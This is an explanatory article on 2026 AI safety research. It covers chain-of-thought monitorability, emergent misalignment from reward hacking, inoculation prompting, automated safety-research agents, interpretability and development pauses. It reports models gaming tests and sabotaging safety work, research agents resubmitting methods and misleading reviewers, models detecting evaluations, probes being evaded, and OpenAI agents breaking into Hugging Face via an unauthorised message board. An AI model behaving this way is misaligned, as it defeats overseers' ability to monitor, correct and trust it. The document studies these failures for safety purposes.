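Around the time of Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that Astra appeared to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. He was more worried that developers would extend the technique until models did nearly all their reasoning in activations. He had helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

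Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as TNW reports. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed the 2025 position paper and agreed that losing readable reasoning would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether Astra's design was a significant step in that direction.

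Pachocki's figure is a good answer to the claim that Astra no longer needs to write out its reasoning. In the earlier example, doubling the number of layers adds 100 dependent steps per token, while writing 1,000 tokens adds almost 100,000. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had reacted to the first reports with alarm, called the architecture less bad than he had assumed. But a limit on depth doesn't show how much a model can do within that limit, and outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design. Pachocki himself called monitorability fragile and said it was declining for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

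### How OpenAI's explanation changed

In September, OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the decline, according to The Stack. It had found that controllability rose with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who was by then working at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. He said OpenAI had not directly trained Astra's chain of thought to look a certain way.

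It was reasonable to suspect direct training of that kind, because OpenAI had disclosed earlier in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in those models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused. One affected model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had a controllability of only 0.3% on long chains of thought, according to The Decoder. Accidental grading therefore doesn't seem enough to produce a result like Astra's.

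Three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026) gave a broader explanation with three parts in *An Alien Mind*. Reasoning models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so private reasoning is harder to separate from supervised text. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining has made them much more capable when they don't write out their reasoning.

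In November, press reports suggested that OpenAI had changed its account. Inc. Russia wrote that the company's researchers had linked the decline to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as growing capability. The original study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), partly supports this. According to its summary, better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models can increase controllability.

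The table sets these findings beside the earlier ones.

| Factor | December 2025 and March 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Large models that reason briefly are harder to monitor than small ones that reason at length | Better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning | Better pretraining improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
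| Reinforcement learning | Monitorability changed little in two large runs; controllability fell sharply in a small model | Controllability rose during Astra's training | Can increase controllability |
| Architecture | | Not the cause of Astra's decline | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |

OpenAI's general account changed, but the November summary does not contradict the September statement about Astra. An architectural change can weaken monitorability in principle and still have had little effect in one model that used it sparingly. The summary does not show how much each possible cause contributed to Astra's decline, so it leaves the dispute with the critics unresolved. A comparison between two models that differ only in whether they have recurrent depth would be much better evidence than either side has offered in public.

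The change on reinforcement learning is more striking because the March and November findings point in opposite directions. Both could be correct, because the March result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, while Astra's training covered many kinds of work, including communication and tool use. If Pachocki is right that supervised messages now mix with private reasoning, training on those messages might also teach a model to control its reasoning. That is a plausible guess, but OpenAI has not shown that it explains the difference.

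OpenAI acknowledges that the two measurements are also imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at avoiding monitors.

The role of pretraining is the most consistent part of the account. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models do better without written reasoning when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports some of OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, the first OpenAI model to use a chain of thought productively, and has since fallen below 0.8. Better prediction seems to have made written reasoning useful at first and less necessary later.

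OpenAI concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This may depend partly on how developers train them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. However, the researchers knew what had caused the problem in those models, and nobody has yet published a comparable test on a model like Astra.

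## Safety fixes found by experiment before they were explained

Developers can reward a model for an informative chain of thought and test the result without knowing what the reward changes inside the network. If many safety problems have fixes like this, safety research can advance by trial and error, as reasoning models did, and it will matter less that explanations come late. In one case, researchers found an easy way to stop bad behaviour from spreading during training, although they still disagree about why it works. In another, AI agents tried about 1,600 training methods against ten known safety failures and kept the ones that scored best.

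### Cheating that spreads

A model rewarded for code that passes tests may learn to end the program before the tests run, or to copy the expected answers into the code. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that this kind of reward hacking could lead to broader misbehaviour. They gave a model hints about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research, fake agreement with its training and reason about harmful goals. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

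Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They used GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that cheating was the practical way to pass. They then looked for misbehaviour in three places:

- Petri, an auditing tool, had another model act out 101 scenarios, and a judge scored the results for eight kinds of misconduct.
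- In an email scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment.
- In a trading firm, it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules in order to gain a larger role.

The overall score averages ten numbers, eight from Petri and one from each scenario, and a higher score means worse behaviour. By the end of training, the models cheated nearly 100% of the time, and the five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misbehaviour rose when the models began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where they never learned to.

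### Permission to cheat

The remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. One prompt in the Llama experiment included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour scores were very similar to those of models that hadn't. Anthropic's researchers had also found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the remedies they tried, and the company has used it in training its production models.

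*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Prompts that described the bad behaviour also worked better than placebo prompts, so the benefit did not come only from adding text.

The method doesn't always help. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found no measurable benefit. In comments below the post, they accepted that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim, which requires giving the right answer as well as avoiding the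 wrong one.

### Why permission might work

The original theory was that a model with permission to cheat is following its instructions when it cheats, so it never learns to defy them. A member of one of the first projects later rejected this in a forum discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. He thought the prompt makes the model's behavior worse than that in the training examples, so training would not strengthen a cheating character.

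Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the prompt had already made Spanish likely, so the examples put little pressure on the model to change its general habits.

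The size of this pressure depends on the loss, the quantity that fine-tuning reduces. An example to which the model gives probability p adds −log p to the loss. If a prompt raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, that word's contribution falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, leaving little for training to correct.

Several results support this account. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt worded much like a working one, but without mentioning the bad behaviour, gave no protection. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did protect against emergent misalignment, although it gives the model no permission for anything. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical version. They write T(M, C) for how strongly model M shows a trait in context C, and recommend choosing the instruction s that makes

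T_bad(M_0, C_s) large and T_good(M_0, C_s) small,

where M_0 is the model before training and C_s is the context with the instruction added. A developer can therefore test a prompt on the untrained model first. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites their finding that prompts which bring out the bad trait more strongly tend to protect better. But Wichers and colleagues say that their model can't make accurate predictions in every case.

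Another experiment by Jose and Stastny counts against the permission theory. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses, and the model then defended this view even in adversarial debates. Under the permission theory, believing that cheating is acceptable should have protected the model, but after it learned to cheat, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no remedy. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad behaviour instead of breaking it. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, but the result shows that a developer could easily approve a harmful fix by checking only the model's stated beliefs.

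Some observations still lack an explanation. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misbehaviour in a protected model, though the prompt had not appeared in training and did not ask for such behaviour. Mallen, who worked on the study by Wichers and colleagues, points out that general prompts worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while his group's fine-tuning experiments needed quite specific ones. Developers know how to apply the method and can partly predict when it will work, but why it works is still uncertain.

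### A feature for a toxic character

Researchers located part of the mechanism behind emergent misalignment within months of its discovery in early 2025. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published that June, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

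The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. They steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour best. The strongest responded to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

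Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Training that rewards wrong car advice strengthens a malicious character, because that character is likely to give such advice, but it also gives bad advice about everything else. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misbehaviour to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and brought it close to normal in misaligned ones. This is closer to a reproducible mechanism than anything yet found for the gains of reasoning models, although Wang and colleagues say it is still poorly understood how these features interact to produce behaviour.

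The quickest repair was fine-tuning on secure code, which did not use the feature. In a model trained on insecure code, 35 steps reduced the misbehaviour to 0.1%. The feature was more useful for detection. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misbehaviour. The test first detected a problem when the bad share reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%.

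A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking (cheating) scored 0% on the main misbehaviour test, yet the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a comparison model. In further tests, the cheating model was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

### Agents that search for fixes

Automated research applies trial and error to safety much more directly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems. The agents worked on small open models, one failure at a time.

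| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
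| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its output |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

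1. An agent read the survey and earlier results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it.
2. A monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared the result before trying again.

For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

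closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, while one that closed half the gap on both would score 50%. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

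According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison because only the agents could test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. The headline figures for deception also make the difference look larger than it was. The agents closed 85% of the gap and human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those six.

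The agents relied heavily on existing research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. In one test, removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although the researchers ran each version only once. The agents were therefore good at choosing and refining known methods, which is useful when nobody can predict which will work.

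In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap on Petri, while the released model closed 72%. But Petri scores guided the search, so this is weaker evidence of general good behaviour than a result on a separate test would be.

### What a score can miss

Trial and error can select only for what researchers measure. Suppose two training methods both stop a model from lying in every test, but one makes it honest in general and the other only when the prompt resembles a test. Both methods earn the same score, so choosing by score would not favor the first. An imperfect score can also become misleading as training continues, which DeepSeek found with its learned reward for helpfulness.

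Experiments have produced something close to the two-method example. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when a prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the training data. This hidden misbehaviour also remained after later training on 10,000 harmless conversations, which casts some doubt on quick repairs checked only with ordinary questions.

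Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Harmless prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could trigger misbehaviour, even if they had the opposite meaning. Misbehaviour was less frequent, but still occurred, when models trained on their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, warn that researchers can misread the method's success if they don't control for the difference between training and test prompts.

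Developers have no tests for some failures. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had missed serious misalignment later found in its models. It added tests for those behaviours but expects that other gaps remain. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could make such gaps more dangerous. Much safety work cannot be scored reliably, so even agents that intend no harm could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model.

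Agents may also exploit the scores they do have. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the monitor caught them partly by reading the agents' chains of thought, which may not stay informative.

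One response is to hide some tests from the search. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also improved behaviour in nearly all the Petri audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not generalise when agents optimised only one benchmark, so varied tests matter. But each hidden benchmark measured a failure the researchers had already named, and they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

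Partly understanding a mechanism can help where the tests are too narrow. The toxic persona feature signalled a problem while the main test still showed 0%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a model's internal state predicts which prompts will bring back suppressed behaviour better than the wording of the prompts does. That evidence is only correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models. Wang and colleagues had an easier task than a developer looking for unknown problems, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it. When they compared activity on the training data alone, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most. But someone would still have had to recognise it as a danger, and the researchers left open whether their method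 could find a failure that nobody had yet seen.

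## Safety research when gains arrive unexplained

Trial and error works best on failures that researchers have already identified. If new abilities keep arriving before anyone can explain them, safety researchers also have to prepare for failures they have not yet seen. They have proposed explaining models faster, using partial explanations, relying on tests, building models that are easier to interpret, and slowing training until the evidence catches up. How well each would work depends on how long explanations take and how much models change in the meantime.

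### What changes during the delay

If an explanation takes L months, and the length of task that models can do doubles every d months, that length grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d).

The first attempt to divide the gains of reasoning models into existing skills and better timing took nine months. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can do doubles every 89 days to seven months or so, depending on the period. If it doubles every four months, a value within that range, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, in nine months. A team that started work when the best model could do one-hour tasks would publish its explanation when the best model could do tasks of nearly five hours.

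| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 8.4 times |
| 21 months | 8 times | 38 times | 145 times |

The first corrections to DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero came after about three months, and after 21 months there was still no reproducible explanation of its gains. Over a delay that long, the result depends so heavily on the doubling time that the bottom row is useless as a forecast.

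The growth also matters less if an explanation of the older model still fits the newer one. Findings about the training formula transfer best. For example, the length bias that Liu and colleagues found affects models of any size trained with the same formula. Experimental precautions, such as repeating a run with random rewards, also carry over.

Steering vectors, probes and features are specific to one network. Researchers can reuse the procedure on a new model, but they have to compute the directions again. For example, Vetter and colleagues found features related to GPT-4o's toxic persona feature in four open-weight models, but they had to search each model separately.

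General claims about the effects of training need retesting. On competition problems, Venhoff and colleagues recovered less of the gain in their larger models, so their conclusion about timing may apply less well to a frontier model. OpenAI's March 2026 results on controllability were a poor guide to Astra six months later.

### Explaining models faster

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei wrote that developers do not understand their own creations. He argues that a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive, and compares relying on it to finding terrorists by asking people if they are one. He wants developers to have the equivalent of an MRI scan that would have a high probability of revealing a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and that they could repeat after treating the problem.

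Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but his forecast was less ambitious. He would bet strongly on reliable scans of very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), but he thought extremely powerful systems could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, reliable scans would probably come too late without extra effort or time.

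Most of Amodei's evidence concerned how quickly interpretability tools had improved. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, although he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Its researchers had also begun tracing circuits, which are groups of features that work together. For instance, when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

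The experiment closest to his goal was a contest in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to work out what it was. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But unlike a developer examining a new model, those teams knew there was a fault to find.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in December 2025 for trying to understand networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares testing a network from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once.

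Gao's second reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working at any time, while a developer who knows why a fix works is more likely to see which changes would break it.

He proposes two kinds of test for measuring progress. In the first, researchers replace a feature's real activity with the activity their explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. In the second, they disable everything outside a supposed circuit and check whether the behaviour persists. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such tests that he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

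The best result he offers is a reduction in the size of circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (parts of a network that move information between tokens). Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. People can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

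The comparison unfairly favors the newer method, because Gao's team trained special models with few connections, while the earlier researchers examined an ordinary one. Gao acknowledges this and accepts that the method cannot scale to frontier models. He hopes it will lead to a fully interpretable model the size of 2018's GPT-1, with recurring patterns that would help researchers understand larger models.

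A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail, which no person could hold in mind. Even an answer to one narrow question would be uncertain unless the researcher could show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. Other parts of a network may also compensate when a researcher disables one, so an experiment can make an important part look unimportant.

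Another commenter replied that the work can be worthwhile without reaching that ideal. They considered a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes either that powerful AI is more than a few years away or that AI will do much of the work.

### Cammarata's claim that networks are already readable

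On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that researchers had misread the main evidence that networks are tangled. His argument would make Amodei's timetable look more realistic.

That evidence is a neuron that responds to several things with no obvious connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A famous example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activity.

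Cammarata explains many of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it learns. One language neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

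His team then audited Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. It treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity, or poles, separately. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the results:

- About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% had two related jobs.
- The team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Cammarata argues that each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to understand, as in a crossword. Mapping a whole network might then be easier than looking for something vague like deception in a mass of unexplained neurons. He concludes that this may be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that final step highly speculative.

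Results for the older model GPT-2 XL look even more dramatic. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sample's margin of error is only about four percentage points, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. Zvi notes that the 1.7% and the new figures are not directly comparable.

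Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look like mixtures of meanings. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries about completeness, since a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with others.

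A calculation shows why complete understanding is hard. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they understand all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Counting the poles with two related jobs as understood raises the chance for each neuron to 97%, but the chance for all 20 is then only 54%. If Cammarata is right that explanations support one another, the chances are not independent and the real figure could be much higher. Researchers who knew every neuron's main job would still have to work out how the neurons interact.

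Zvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI employees outside interpretability were treating the essay as a revelation, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was fine. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful response, compares neural networks to steam engines, which people used long before they developed thermodynamics. It also concedes that Cammarata may be wrong about his result or what it means, and cites a warning by Anthropic's Chris Olah that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

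The audit is preliminary, and Goodfire has yet to publish the technical companion paper. Researchers could usefully test the method on reasoning models by comparing the neurons of a base model with those of its trained version, identifying which changes produced the gain, and predicting the effect of reversing one of them. Success would weaken the claim that explanation must lag behind capability. The GPT-2 XL results also hint that better AI tools can speed up interpretability. If so, the delay L would shrink as models improve, and the calculation that fixes L at nine months would be too pessimistic.

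### Making use of partial understanding

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had taken a different approach in December 2025, when it moved away from trying to explain networks completely. It now looks for partial understanding that helps with a particular safety problem. This assumes that developers can use a signal from inside a network without knowing how the network produces it.

Disappointment with sparse autoencoders had made the change attractive. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features, and many features were vaguer than their labels suggested. The Stanford commentary *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering with them. It also mentions the broader criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple analysis of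 the data. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further, arguing that networks are too complex for bottom-up explanation to be a sensible goal.

Simple probes already have practical uses. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which classifiers read a model's activations at every token. When a classifier flags a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Developers can train a classifier to recognise the activity that accompanies a break-in without knowing how the network plans one, but they need examples of that activity.

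The main danger is that training may make a deception probe unreliable. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever the probe detects activity along a direction associated with deception, but still reward deceptive answers for completing the task. The model could get the most reward by representing deception along another direction. The probe would then no longer detect the deception, even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

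Supporters of partial methods reply that developers can keep the probe's signal out of training and use it only to raise alarms or choose between finished models. This should slow the problem but may not prevent it, because developers who repeatedly discard models that trigger the probe are still selecting for models that don't. Ambitious interpretability might be less vulnerable, because an explanation of the whole computation would be harder to evade than a single direction, but no such explanation exists yet for a large model.

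### Relying on tests

Behavioural tests can start as soon as a model exists, so the delay in explaining gains affects them least. The safety policies of leading developers already depend on them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and before and after deployment. Agents that search for safety fixes also depend on tests.

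Even tests that find no failures leave some risk. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, a developer can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A model that people use a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use.

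OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, employees saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests. It reports that when it improved the model's results on these tests, the model also behaved more safely in actual use. This is good evidence that tests can improve behaviour that nobody has explained. But developers can learn this way only if they notice the first failure and can recover from it.

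A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, and partial understanding of the model can help with this. Anthropic used a probe to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview detected it was being tested between 8% and 17% of the time. It then suppressed the corresponding activity to see how the model would behave without it. OpenAI recommends that developers track this awareness and set levels that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These measures make tests more trustworthy, but the tests then depend on a tool that reads the network, so a strategy based on behaviour alone may not be enough for the most capable models.

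### Choosing models that stay readable

A developer could make readability a requirement when choosing a training method or an architecture, instead of relying on it as a side effect. OpenAI recommends a modest version of this in its guidelines, which advise against showing a model's chain of thought to automated graders because rewarding acceptable reasoning may teach the model to hide the rest. Gao's models with few connections are a more radical version, since their designers accept a different kind of network to get circuits that people can follow.

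This strategy assumes either that readable models can remain competitive or that developers will accept a loss, and both are uncertain. Better pretraining appears to make written reasoning less necessary, so a developer that wanted to preserve it might have to give up some of the general improvement customers pay for. Gao suggests a compromise for circuits, in which developers make only part of a network sparse or connect a sparse model to an ordinary one on a narrow range of tasks. That would limit the loss, but also how much they could explain.

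Shared rules could remove the disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability.

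OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. A rule based on perplexity alone could easily have missed the arrival of reasoning models such as R1, which shares its base model with the weaker V3. The other evaluations would have to detect gains of this kind.

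### Slowing training until the evidence catches up

METR found that developers' early safety policies set conditions for halting development if a company's precautions were not good enough. In 2026, OpenAI paused work several times.

The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

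In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company gave this incident as one reason for slowing down. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes several of the resulting restrictions, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of a later pause. The main ones were:

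| When | What OpenAI paused | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Frontier models in research clusters, where their work could run code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
| From 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's possible cyber capability |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Both of these |
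| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had got limited internet access through a configuration error |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any incident.

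These pauses were long enough to repair security weaknesses and expand monitoring, but far too short to wait for explanations, which might take nine months. If task length doubles every four months, an 11-day pause prevents about 6% growth, and a six-week delay prevents about 27%.

In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued that export controls on chips could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of that lead to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems. A one-year delay would cover the nine months that the first partial account of reasoning models took. But he thought that if China and the democracies reached powerful AI at the same time, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

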